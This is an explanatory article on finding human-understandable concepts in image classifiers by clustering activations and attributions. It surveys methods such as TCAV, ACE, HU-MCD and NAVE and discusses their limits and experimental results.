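# Finding human-understandable concepts in image models by clustering activations and attributions

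## What is being clustered, and why

Concept discovery by clustering is a set of techniques for finding out what a trained image classifier has learned. An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as zebra, police van and basketball. To produce the scores, it typically computes millions of intermediate numbers, which nobody can read directly. An algorithm sorts those numbers into groups, and researchers check whether the image patches in each group share something a person would recognise, such as wheels, stripes or a watermark. A *concept* is a recurring visual pattern that a person can recognise and name. A *concept cluster* is a group that an algorithm proposes as one concept.

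The work matters because test accuracy does not show how a classifier arrives at its answers. The classifier may rely on a *spurious cue*, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but has nothing to do with the object, such as a source tag on most of the pictures of one class. A list of the patterns a network responds to would expose such a cue, provided that the network's predictions depend on those patterns.

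### The two halves of a classifier

The usual description splits the network into two parts. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, write the classifier as f(x) = g(h(x)), where x is the image. The function h covers the network from the input up to a layer the analyst chooses, and its outputs are that layer's *activations*. The function g covers the rest of the network and turns the activations into class scores. *FACE* (2025) uses the same split with the letters g and h swapped, and describes concept discovery as clustering or factorising the activations, typically for a set of images from one class.

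A layer of a convolutional network runs the same detectors at every position of a grid over the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) pictures the resulting numbers as a cube. Two axes give the position in the image, and the third gives the *channel*, the detector that produced each number. The numbers from all the channels at one position form a *feature vector*, which describes one patch of the image and is therefore natural to cluster.

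The size of the cube changes with depth. ResNet-50 is one of the networks that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. It takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels and processes it in five stages:

| Stage | Grid | Channels | Pixels between neighbouring positions |
|---|---|---|---|
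| 1 | 112 × 112 | 64 | 2 |
| 2 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 4 |
| 3 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 8 |
| 4 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 16 |
| 5 | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 32 |

At the last stage, only 49 positions remain per image, so 50 photographs of zebras give 2,450 feature vectors, each 2,048 numbers long. The network then averages each image's vectors over the 49 positions, which discards location, and one linear layer computes the class scores from the average.

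Deeper layers lose spatial detail, but their channels respond to more complicated things. In GoogLeNet, the network examined in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, early layers detect edges and later ones detect shapes and object parts. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024) found the same trade-off in *Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation* when they clustered feature vectors from several depths. Shallow layers gave groups that followed the edges in the picture, while the last block alone gave coarse blobs. In vision transformers, the other common design, the grid does not shrink, because they cut the image into patches and carry one vector per patch, called a token, through all their layers.

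Naming channels one at a time works poorly because there are too many of them and they do not correspond neatly to words. GoogLeNet, for example, has several floppy-ear detectors that respond to ears of slightly different length or droopiness. Many channels also rise and fall together, so it is reasonable to treat them as one unit, which motivates clustering. Clustering also assumes that activations lying close together come from patches that look alike to people. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) base their method on earlier evidence that distance in the late layers of large ImageNet networks tracks perceived similarity.

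All of this requires access to h. Researchers often call neural networks "black boxes", a phrase with two easily confused meanings. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses it for the classical view of networks as prediction machines whose workings are opaque. The analyst may have all the weights and activations but find them hard to understand. Clustering methods apply to black boxes in this sense. The phrase can also mean a sealed system, such as a commercial service that accepts an image and returns only scores.

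*OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) studies image classifiers without access to their weights, gradients or activations. It uses a multimodal language model to list the concepts in a picture, finds each one with a segmentation model, paints it out, and records how far the score of the predicted class falls. This directly tests whether the prediction depended on the removed concept, which clustering does not do. But it cannot find a pattern that the classifier uses if the language model doesn't list it. Clustering starts from the classifier's own activations or attributions, so it can, at least in principle, find patterns that nobody thought to ask about.

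### Attribution maps and their limits

Activations are the values a layer computes for an image. An *attribution map* scores each pixel or internal unit by how much it contributed to one particular prediction. Overlaid on the image in colour, the map becomes a heatmap, which *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists as the most common way to show which regions mattered.

Attributions can be computed in many ways. The simplest is to take the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel changed a little. For units inside the network, a common method multiplies the activation by the derivative of the score with respect to it, so a unit gets a high attribution only if it is active and the output is sensitive to it. Other methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, start from the output and pass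 "relevance" back from layer to layer, as *Show and Tell* (2025) describes it.

A heatmap shows where the evidence for a prediction lies but not what the evidence is, a limitation that *CRAFT* (2022) takes as its starting point. The same bright patch on a zebra's flank could mean the stripes, the colour contrast, the texture of the hair or the outline of the body. Each map also covers only one picture. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two cat photographs in which the ears are brighter on one map than on the other. The two maps don't show how important ears are for the class "cat", and the only way to find out is to go through the pictures by hand. People are not good at this. Ghorbani and colleagues cite an experiment in which subjects who saw identical explanations confidently found support for contradictory conclusions.

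Worse, some attribution maps reflect little of what the network has learned. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) describes a test in which several attribution methods produced similar maps for a trained network and for one with random weights. The methods that passed tended to give noisy maps.

Attribution can still be useful. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* applies it to the hidden layers, to find out whether the floppy ear detected at some position contributed to the label "labrador retriever". An attribution map is also a list of numbers, so an algorithm can sort thousands of maps into a few groups, and a person doesn't have to inspect them one by one.

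### k-means

The workhorse for the sorting is k-means. It takes a set of points, here feature vectors or attribution maps, and a number k, and looks for k centres that lie as close to the points as possible. The quantity to minimise is the sum of squared errors,

SSE = Σ ‖x − c(x)‖²,

where the sum runs over all points x, and c(x) is the centre nearest to x.

The standard algorithm starts with k provisional centres and alternates between two steps. It assigns every point to its nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average of its assigned points, called the *centroid* of the cluster. Take the numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10 with k = 2, and start with centres at 1 and 2. The first assignment puts 1 in one cluster and 2, 9 and 10 in the other, so the centres move to 1 and 7. Now 2 is closer to 1 than to 7, so it joins the first cluster. The centres move to 1.5 and 9.5, after which nothing changes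 and the algorithm stops. It always stops, because neither step can raise the SSE and there are only finitely many ways to divide the points.

Arthur and Vassilvitskii point out in *k-means++* that k-means can stop at a result arbitrarily worse than the best one, and that an unlucky start can merge two real groups that the algorithm then never separates. Their method spreads out the starting centres. Each new centre is a data point drawn with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centre already chosen. The expected error is then at most 8(ln k + 2) times the optimum, or about 42 times for k = 25. This bound is loose, and results in practice are much better. On artificial data with 25 well-separated groups, the average error over 20 runs fell from about 48,050 with uniformly random starts to about 15.8 with k-means++.

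Choosing k is harder. Minimising the SSE doesn't work, because each added centre lowers it until it reaches zero. A popular rule of thumb is to plot the SSE against k and pick the "elbow" where the curve flattens. Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, tried eight formal versions of this rule on toy data. For points spread uniformly over an area, which should count as one cluster, they gave between four and six. He recommends older criteria, such as the variance ratio, which compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them and corrects for k. Even the variance ratio will split uniform data into several clusters unless the user also sets a threshold for deciding that there are none.

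The k-means algorithm returns exactly k clusters whatever the data look like, so producing 25 groups from a network's activations is no evidence that the network has 25 concepts, or any. The evidence has to come from looking at what is in the groups and testing what they do.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues start with a concept that a person has chosen. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras. She collects photographs of striped things (thirty images from a search engine were enough in some of the experiments) and random photographs, and runs both sets through h. She then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in activation space, and the direction perpendicular to it, pointing toward the striped side, is the *concept activation vector*, or CAV. A CAV is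 one kind of *concept vector*, a direction or point in activation space that represents a concept.

The next step measures whether moving in that direction raises the class score. For an image x,

S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v,

where v is the CAV and g stands here for the score of the one class under study. S(x) is the slope of the zebra score as the activations move a small step towards "striped". TCAV, short for Testing with CAVs, reports the fraction of zebra images for which S(x) is positive. If 90 out of 100 zebra photographs have a positive slope, the score is 0.9. A score near 0.5 means no consistent effect.

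Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training with different random photographs, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In two widely used networks, they found many expected associations, such as red with fire engines and stripes with zebras. The vectors also revealed biases in the example pictures. For example, the photographs of stripes most similar to a "CEO" vector showed pinstripes.

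Clustering methods that use the TCAV score share its weaknesses. The score measures how often a concept raises the class score, but not by how much. A concept that slightly raises the zebra score in every photograph therefore gets a perfect 1, higher than a concept that raises it a lot in four photographs out of five. TCAV can also give a high score to a concept the network doesn't use, if that concept is correlated with one it does use. Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, describe a dataset of bars in which the vertical ones are red and the horizontal ones green. A network that classifies these bars by orientation alone still gets a high TCAV score for colour.

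The choice of random photographs adds noise. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of the vector shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. The score may not stabilize in the same way, because an image's slope can change sign if it is close to zero, however little the vector varies. They recommend averaging over several runs, which helps.

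Clustering is meant to remove a more basic limitation of TCAV, which can only test concepts that somebody has already thought of and collected pictures for. Ghorbani and colleagues object that the space of possible concepts is endless and that people may fail to pick the right ones. For example, an analyst who does not suspect that a model relies on a spurious cue such as a watermark will not collect pictures of watermarks. Clustering gathers the examples automatically. The members of a cluster serve as the examples of a concept, and their centroid can serve as the concept vector. This is close to a variant of CAVs that Wenkmann and Garreau discuss, which skips the linear classifier and subtracts the mean activation of the random images from that of the concept images.

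### Three demands on a concept

If no person chose the examples, something else has to establish that a cluster deserves the name of a concept. Ghorbani and colleagues, whose method ACE clusters pieces of images, set out three demands:

- *Meaningfulness*: an example of the concept means something on its own, and different people attach similar meanings to it. A single pixel fails; a patch of fur may pass.
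- *Coherency*: the examples look like one another and unlike the examples of other concepts.
- *Importance*: the presence of the concept is necessary for the correct prediction of the class.

"Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations" does not present its three requirements for a concept as a complete list, and importance is the least settled of them. The paper defines an important concept as one that is necessary for the prediction, but ACE measures importance with TCAV, which tests whether a small change to the activations in the concept's direction would raise the class score. A concept can pass that test without being necessary. The paper's example, that the object is necessary and the background colour is not, is also slightly overstated. It is false for a network that has learned to rely on the background, and finding such networks is a large part of the method's purpose.

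A cluster can satisfy the first two demands and fail the third. Almost every photograph of a police van has asphalt in it. Patches of asphalt form a tidy cluster because they look alike, and anyone can name them. But when Ghorbani and colleagues scored the clusters for this class, they found that the lettering on the van was important and the asphalt was not. More generally, Ayonrinde and Jaburi call clustering a "primitive" form of explanation. It simplifies the network, and one can test how well the clusters predict the network's behaviour, but it does not identify causes.

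Activations are particularly prone to this failure. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) compared each channel's activation in ResNet-50 with its contribution to the network's top score, over 50,000 images. The activations they examined are never negative, but contributions can be, so a strongly active channel may lower the score. At every layer they tested, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were. They then grouped channels by each measure, using a sparse autoencoder (a small network that rebuilds its input from a few components) instead of k-means, and switched off the most important channels in the group tied to a given class. With groups built from contributions, they could eliminate recognition of that class by switching off fewer channels than with groups built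 from activations.

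## Clustering image segments by their activations

Ghorbani and colleagues devised Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE) to collect examples of a concept without having a person choose them. ACE cuts photographs of one class into segments, clusters the segments by their activations, and ranks the clusters by their importance to the class. Many later methods keep some of these steps and replace others.

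### The steps of ACE

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception-V3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, for 100 randomly chosen classes. For each class they selected 50 training photographs. Fifty was enough because TCAV needs only 10 to 20 examples of a concept, and a pattern typical of the class usually appears in many of the photographs.

ACE first divides each photograph into segments with SLIC, a fast algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into compact patches called *superpixels*. It does this three times, producing 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, object parts and textures. This gives 145 segments per photograph and about 7,250 per class, many of them overlapping. Because SLIC uses only colour and position, some segments straddle two objects or show nothing recognisable. Ghorbani and colleagues considered neural networks that assign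 every pixel to a meaningful category, but these need more computation, and most cannot segment at several resolutions.

Next, ACE computes the activations of each segment. Segments have irregular outlines, but Inception-V3 takes rectangular images of a standard size, so ACE crops the segment, pads it with grey (a pixel value of 117.5, which the network treats as zero) and stretches the result to the standard size, ignoring its original proportions. It then runs this image through the network and records the activations of a late layer called "mixed_8". This layer gave the best compromise between earlier layers, which were better at matching textures and colours, and later ones, which were better at matching objects.

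ACE then runs k-means on the activations with k = 25. Ghorbani and colleagues also tried affinity propagation, which sets the number of clusters automatically, but k-means gave better results. Affinity propagation typically produced 30 to 70 clusters, which they had to merge in a second round. In each cluster, ACE keeps the 40 segments nearest the centroid, on the reasoning that a segment far from the centroid is either meaningless or belongs to a concept too rare to form its own cluster.

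Some whole clusters go too. With 50 photographs, a cluster stays if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- Its segments come from more than 25 photographs.
- Its segments come from at least 13 photographs, and there are more than 50 of them.
- It has more than 100 segments.

The rules are meant to remove patterns that are not typical of the class. For example, a single photograph of a police van on a lawn can yield dozens of near-identical pieces of grass, which form a tight cluster. The size conditions make sense only if ACE counts the segments before trimming each cluster to 40, although the paper describes the trimming first. The last condition is lenient, because the average cluster has 290 segments before trimming, and one with 101 pieces of the same lawn would pass.

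Finally, ACE computes a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using its segments as the examples. Analysts can replace TCAV with another importance measure and change the other settings, so the list of concepts for a class depends partly on their choices. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool that includes ACE, also defaults to 50 photographs and the same three resolutions, but it uses the "mixed4c" layer and makes 10 clusters.

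### What ACE found

Many of the results match common sense. For "police van", the top concepts included the tyres and the police logo. For "carousel", the lights mattered more than the seats.

For the "basketball" class, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 basketball training photographs they checked, so a network can learn to recognise most of these pictures by the clothes. But the ranking is based on TCAV scores, so it doesn't show that the network would fail without the jerseys.

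In a second experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether a class's concepts are enough for a correct prediction without their usual arrangement. They pasted segments from the class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image, and made 100 such images per class. The network classified more than 80% of the images correctly in 20 of the classes, including "zebra" and "liner", and more than 40% in over half of the classes. Guessing among 1,000 classes would get 0.1% right. Patches of zebra skin seem to be enough for the network to predict "zebra" even when they don't form an animal. However, some of the pasted pieces may have been large, since cutting a photograph into 15 segments can leave much of an object in one piece.

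### Incoherent and duplicate clusters

ACE sometimes returns a cluster whose members have nothing obvious in common. The cause may be a bad segment or a clustering error, or the network may treat segments as similar even though they look different to people. In that last case, the cluster would describe the network correctly, and the mistake would be to assume that segments with similar activations look similar to people. Ghorbani and colleagues call such clusters rare and report that none ranked among the five most important for any of the 100 classes, so someone who reads only the top of the list is unlikely to see one. But a cluster that mixes several patterns may score low because its average direction represents none of them well, even if the network uses one of them.

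ACE can also return several clusters that a person would call one concept. In one class, it put wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces in separate clusters, all with similarly high TCAV scores. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network distinguishes these surfaces or whether the three clusters should be merged. The number of clusters is not evidence for either answer, because it was set to 25 in advance.

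ACE did much worse outside ImageNet. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020) tested it on networks trained on CIFAR, which contains tiny photographs, and QuickDraw, which contains sketches. The experimenters tried 3 to 15 segments and settled on 5, because smaller pieces were often too small to mean anything. On CIFAR, the clusters had almost no consistency and mixed pieces of background with unrelated pieces of objects. On QuickDraw, segmentation worked poorly because the drawings were sparse and grey. The paper explains the CIFAR result by saying that ACE needs activations that track perceived similarity, which are unlikely in a network not trained on ImageNet. If so, ACE works best on networks that have learned a rich set of visual patterns, and an analyst who applies it to a small specialised classifier should check the clusters with particular care.

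### The problem with cut-out segments

A piece of a van stretched to fill the frame on a grey background does not resemble the images in ImageNet, so its activations may reflect the grey background, the outline or the stretching as well as the van. *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (2022) and *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) both list resizing and padding among ACE's shortcomings, and *CRAFT* adds that the filler value can bias the concepts found.

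To test how fillers affect predictions, Jain, Salman and colleagues covered parts of ImageNet photographs with black squares of 16 × 16 pixels and recorded what ResNet-50 predicted (*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, 2022). When they covered half of each image at random, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", because the network was classifying the pattern of squares. Its predictions were already largely unrelated to the photograph when a quarter of the image was covered.

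The colour of the filler also matters. Jain and colleagues tested LIME, a method that scores regions of an image by hiding them, with eight filler colours. For ResNet-50, explanations produced with different colours agreed barely more than random ones. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 need a filler because they slide their detectors over a complete grid. Vision transformers can avoid the problem by leaving out the tokens of the hidden patches.

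These experiments are indirect evidence against ACE because they measure predictions, while ACE compares activations. Scattered black squares are also an especially misleading kind of filler. ACE pads every segment with the same grey, so some of the distortion may cancel out when it compares segments. People also find most of ACE's clusters coherent, which would be unlikely if the padding dominated the activations.

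The grey padding can distort the ranking more than the clustering. TCAV takes a direction learned from padded segments and applies it to ordinary photographs. If the random images used to train the linear classifier are also ordinary photographs, the classifier can partly tell them apart from the segments by the grey. The "jersey" direction would then point partly towards "grey padding". *FACE* reports that ACE did substantially worse than three factorisation methods when the concepts were removed or inserted, and points to artefacts at segment borders. But the comparison did not isolate the cause, because the methods differ in many other ways.

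Stretching helps match the same pattern at different sizes. For example, ACE put two car windows in one cluster although one was twice as big as the other. In other applications, the analyst also wants to know about size. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) compares ACE with a method that keeps patches at their original scale, on industrial images such as metal nuts and castings. In one comparison, ACE's best configuration extracted ten valid concepts on average, only half of them meaningful, while SPACE extracted one relevant concept. SPACE also uses a different clustering step and concentrates on the most important patches, so scale may account for only part of the difference.

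Another objection is that ACE discards most of the segments. It keeps 25 clusters of at most 40 segments each, so at most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments remain. Because segments overlap, the fraction of image area lost is smaller than the fraction of segments lost, but ACE doesn't measure it. The discarded segments could contain a pattern that the network relies on, and ACE's output wouldn't show that it was missing.

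### HU-MCD: better segments and no filler

Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues presented HU-MCD, a successor to ACE, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (CVPR 2025). HU-MCD clusters image segments, as ACE does, but changes how it cuts them out, feeds them to the network and groups them. The researchers tested it on ResNet-50 with ten ImageNet classes and 400 training photographs per class.

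HU-MCD cuts images into segments with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a neural network from Meta that outlines objects and their parts in almost any picture. HU-MCD uses SAM's finest division and keeps every segment that covers at least 1% of the image, which is about 500 pixels in a 224 × 224 image.

To avoid a filler colour, HU-MCD adapts a technique called *layer masking* from Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*. The network receives the image together with a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that marks which positions are visible, and every layer updates both:

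1. Before each convolution, the hidden positions next to the segment's edge take on the average of their visible neighbours. This repeats outwards until the padding is as wide as the layer's detectors, which therefore never meet a sudden jump from image to filler.
2. The layer computes its output. An output position counts as visible if at least one visible position lay within its detector's reach.
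3. The next layer receives the new activations and the new mask, and ignores the values at hidden positions.

At the end, the network averages over the visible positions only. If a segment occupies 7 of the 49 positions in the last grid, the network divides the sum by 7. Dividing by 49, as usual, would make a segment's activations look weak just because the segment is small.

Balasubramanian and Feizi removed more and more of each image and averaged ResNet-50's accuracy across all the amounts removed. When they removed small squares in random order, the average was 0.24 with grey filler and 0.58 with layer masking. When they removed SLIC superpixels, the kind of segment ACE uses, it was 0.42 with grey filler and 0.54 with layer masking. The gain was smaller because missing superpixels look less like a maze or a crossword than missing squares do. They also found that the shape of a removed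 region can reveal what was in it, as with a pair of sunglasses, and that layer masking reduced this effect.

Grobrügge and colleagues let the first layer process the unmasked image and start masking afterwards. They do this because SAM's masks follow the edges of objects closely, so padding a cut-out tyre with its own colour could erase its round shape. With the first layer unmasked, the network also receives information from a narrow band around the segment. For large pieces of background, however, this band would trace the outline of the missing object. If a segment covers more than 25% of the image, HU-MCD therefore shrinks its mask by the width of the first layer's detectors, which is 7 pixels in ResNet-50. Grobrügge and colleagues call this approach pragmatic and admit that it has flaws.

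Grobrügge and colleagues also compared layer masking with two kinds of grey filler, using tests that remove or insert the most important concepts. One grey version left each segment at its original size and place, and the other cropped and stretched it, as ACE does. Layer masking gave the best results, and the two grey versions performed about equally. The similarity between the grey versions surprised them, since a small segment left in place is surrounded by far more grey than a cropped one. They conclude that size and proportions must matter too, so that stretching cancels the benefit of having less grey. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't measure the two effects separately.

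HU-MCD replaces k-means with *sparse subspace clustering*, which *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* had already used to find concepts. k-means groups vectors that are close together, whereas sparse subspace clustering groups vectors that lie on the same line or plane through the origin, or on a higher-dimensional equivalent. For example, given the vectors (1, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 1), k-means with k = 2 groups (1, 0) with (0, 1), because they are only about 1.4 apart, while (1, 0) and (10, 0) are 9 apart. But if the direction of an activation vector encodes the pattern and its length encodes the strength, (1, 0) belongs with (10, 0), which represents the same pattern more strongly.

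The algorithm finds such groups by writing each vector as a combination of the others,

xᵢ = Σ cᵢⱼ xⱼ (j ≠ i),

while keeping the sum of the absolute weights |cᵢⱼ| small. In practice it tolerates some error. The penalty on the weights favours combinations of a few vectors, which tend to come from the same line or plane as xᵢ. Large weights therefore connect vectors that belong together, and a second algorithm divides the resulting network of connections into clusters.

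The user still has to set the number of clusters. HU-MCD uses the average number of segments that SAM finds per image of the class, which ranged from 11 for "airliner" to 20 for "police van". Unlike ACE's fixed 25, this number adapts to the class, but it can exceed the number of concepts when images contain many objects of the same kind, such as a herd of zebras. Like MCD, HU-MCD then describes each cluster by a subspace, which lets it measure how much of the classifier's weights for a class the concepts don't explain.

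The clusters include parts of objects, whole objects and surroundings. One cluster for "tailed frog" consisted of human hands, a likely spurious cue, since people often hold the frogs they photograph. In a test, 41 participants matched image regions to HU-MCD's clusters far more accurately than to ACE's.

### Human categories in the segmenter

Grobrügge and colleagues credit much of this improvement to SAM, which they describe as trained on human-annotated masks. It is therefore unclear whether the concepts come from the classifier or from the people who annotated the masks.

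Those people influenced SAM indirectly. Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) report in *Segment Anything* that professional annotators worked with early versions of SAM to produce 10.2 million masks. In the first stage, they were advised to outline objects they could name or describe, in order of prominence, and to move on if a mask took more than 30 seconds. A version of SAM trained on the results then generated 1.1 billion masks by itself, and the default SAM learned only from those. SAM does not learn a list of categories from the annotators, but it probably inherits from them a preference for things with clear boundaries that a person would pick out.

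This preference limits which concepts HU-MCD can find more than it affects how they are grouped or ranked. If SAM outlines a wheel, the classifier's activations still determine which other segments the wheel is grouped with, and the classifier's weights determine how much the cluster matters. A wheel that the network doesn't use should get a low score. But HU-MCD can't find a pattern that SAM doesn't segment, such as a texture that is never separated from the object it covers. It also discards a source tag at the start if the tag covers less than 1% of the image. SLIC is just as independent of the classifier, but its finest segments often cut across objects, so ACE can find a patch of skin or asphalt by itself.

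Choi and Lim (2025) report in *ConceptScope* that HU-MCD typically finds coarse concepts such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky", and struggles with textures, colours and subtypes. Their own method, which uses a sparse autoencoder, distinguishes commercial airplanes from military aircraft and flying from landing. This difference is consistent with the worry about SAM but doesn't prove it, because Choi and Lim analysed CLIP, a large model trained on images and captions, which may separate kinds of aircraft that ResNet-50 does not.

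The zebra is a harder case for HU-MCD. ACE's pasted images suggest that patches of striped skin can be enough for the network to predict "zebra", but SAM is more likely to outline the whole animal, or its head and legs, than a patch of its skin. A cluster of zebras would be easy to name and would probably get a high score, but it would not show whether the network responds to the animal's stripes or its shape.

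## Clustering feature maps directly, and choosing the layer and number of clusters

ACE and HU-MCD can only find patterns that their segmenter cuts out. Other methods run the whole photograph through the network once and cluster the resulting feature vectors, so they don't have to fill in the area around a segment or stretch it. However, a feature vector in a late layer depends on pixels far outside its own patch, so grass next to a dog may get different activations from the same grass in an empty field. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) feeds cut-out segments back through the network to remove the influence of the surroundings.

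### From activations to a segmentation

The basic idea is older than ACE. *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* (2017) describes running k-means on the feature vectors of one layer, typically with 200 clusters for each kind of object. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Neuro-Activated Vision Explanations*, combine several layers in a method they call NAVE. Applied to the last three stages of ResNet-50, it works as follows:

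1. Enlarge the activations of each stage to a common grid by interpolation. Boubekki and colleagues recommend the grid of the earliest layer used, here 28 × 28. Each of the 784 positions now has three vectors, with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 numbers.
2. Divide each vector by its length, so that it has length 1.
3. Divide it again by one plus its number of channels, here 513, 1,025 or 2,049.
4. Join the three vectors at each position into one vector of 3,584 numbers.
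5. Run k-means on the joined vectors.
6. Colour each position by its cluster. The result is a segmentation, a map that divides the picture into regions.

Step 2 makes k-means compare directions. For two vectors u and v of length 1 with an angle θ between them,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ.

The vectors (1, 0) and (10, 0), which k-means separated in the earlier example, therefore become identical.

Step 3 gives more weight to the earliest layer NAVE includes. A given angle in the 512-channel layer adds (2,049/513)², or about 16, times as much to the squared distance as the same angle in the 2,048-channel layer. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (2024), a forerunner of NAVE by the same researchers, warns against giving too much weight to early layers, which respond mainly to edges. But it also reports that the regions became less meaningful for ResNets without steps 2 and 3.

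Clustering many images at once takes a lot of memory. At the size above, 800 photographs give 2.2 billion numbers. *ECLAD* (Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe, 2022), which describes every pixel separately, has the same problem. It uses a version of k-means that updates the cluster centres from one small batch of data at a time, as *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* (2023) explains.

### One picture or a whole class

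NAVE can cluster the positions of a single image, usually with k = 5. This shows how the network divides up that image, but the cluster numbers are arbitrary, so cluster 3 in one image doesn't correspond to cluster 3 in the next. To find concepts that recur across images, the analyst pools the positions from many images and clusters them together.

Boubekki and colleagues did this for 800 pictures of birds, with ten clusters and a ResNet-18 trained on STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Two of the clusters covered backgrounds. Another covered heads, eyes, tails and long feathers, but also watermarks. They conclude that the network treats all of these as signs of a bird. That may be right, but with only ten clusters, small details could also be grouped together just because they differ from everything else. In the forerunner paper, three of five attribution methods gave a matching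 cluster the highest average score in correctly classified pictures, which is modest evidence that the network uses it. The cluster would still fail ACE's coherency requirement, since a beak and a watermark do not look alike.

NAVE itself cannot show which clusters affect the prediction, because it uses only the encoder, the part of the network before the final classifier.

The regions depend on what the network has learned. In a photograph of a person in front of a car, an encoder trained on STL-10, which has no class for people, separated the person at k = 10 but not at k = 5. An encoder trained on ImageNet separated the person at both. Boubekki and colleagues attribute this to a "person" class in ImageNet, but the 1,000 standard classes include only a few specific kinds of people, such as scuba divers. A more likely reason is that people appear in the photographs of many other classes,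 for example playing basketball or holding frogs.

### A watermark in chest X-rays

Boubekki and colleagues also tested whether the clusters reveal a known spurious cue. They trained ResNet-50 to predict pneumonia from chest X-rays taken at one hospital. In a copy of the dataset, they added a small black box at a random place on every image without pneumonia, so the box alone was enough to predict the label. They trained on both versions with and without augmentation (random changes to the training images, for example in colour or orientation). Then they clustered the activations of the last two blocks over 200 images, with k = 10.

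With clean data and augmentation, the clusters separated the lungs and split them into upper and lower parts. With the boxes and no augmentation, this structure disappeared, and the clusters picked out the box and a part of the abdomen below the lungs, but apparently no other organ. The region around the box was far larger than the box. The coarse grid may partly explain this, since neighbouring positions at this depth are at least 16 pixels apart. With both the boxes and augmentation, the box had much less effect on the map.

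An analyst who knew nothing about the boxes would probably notice that the lungs were missing. But a cluster that reacts to a box is not enough to diagnose a shortcut, because the encoders trained on clean data also gave a different map when a box covered part of a lung, though not when it lay near the liver. The researchers illustrate this with two X-rays, so the experiment shows what a shortcut can look like but gives little evidence of how often NAVE would catch one.

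### Grouping whole images

*Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski, 2022) clusters whole images by the activations of one layer. It first summarises each channel over all positions, so that an animal is treated the same whether it is on the left or the right of the picture. Different summaries can separate different images. If a channel outputs 0, 0, 0 and 8 at four positions in one image, and 2, 2, 2 and 2 in another, the mean is 2 in both cases, but the maximum is 8 in the first and 2 in the second. In an early layer of Inception-V3, using the maximum grouped pictures with an artificial white background with pictures that merely contained bright areas. The mean together with the standard deviation separated these pictures best.

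Next, they divide each channel by its largest absolute value over all images, so that channels with a wide range don't dominate, and cluster the results. One cluster in a late layer of a ResNet-50 variant consisted of people holding fish. The researchers looked at the ImageNet training pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, and found that almost all show someone holding the fish. The network may therefore have learned to recognize the context instead of the fish.

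This kind of grouping is good for spotting such habits in a dataset, but it doesn't show where in the image the shared pattern is. The fish images could be grouped together because of the hands, the fish, the pose or all three. The results also depend on the images supplied, since a concept missing from them can't form a group. Larger samples generally give finer groups. Bäuerle and colleagues recommend testing the groups with TCAV or combining them with attribution.

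### Linking clusters in one layer to clusters in the next

The methods so far describe each layer, or blend of layers, separately. Kowal and colleagues connect clusters across layers for one class at a time by extending TCAV to measure the effect of an early concept on a later concept instead of on the class score. In a network that recognises tow trucks, for example, a cluster of wheels and a cluster of asphalt both fed into a later cluster of wheels on the road.

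Kim, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Decompose the Model*, link clusters across all of ImageNet, so that classes can share concepts. They take one feature vector per layer from each of 50,000 images. They draw each position with a probability proportional to its contribution to the output, because uniform sampling would fill the sample with sky and other backgrounds. They then use bisecting k-means, which splits the data in two and keeps splitting clusters until it reaches a preset number. The centroids are the concept vectors, and the method approximates every feature vector as a weighted sum of a few of them.

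To measure how much concept q in one layer contributes to concept t in a later layer, the researchers propose Generalized Integrated Gradients:

GIG(q → t) = Σₚ uₚq ∫₀¹ ∂T(α)/∂uₚq dα.

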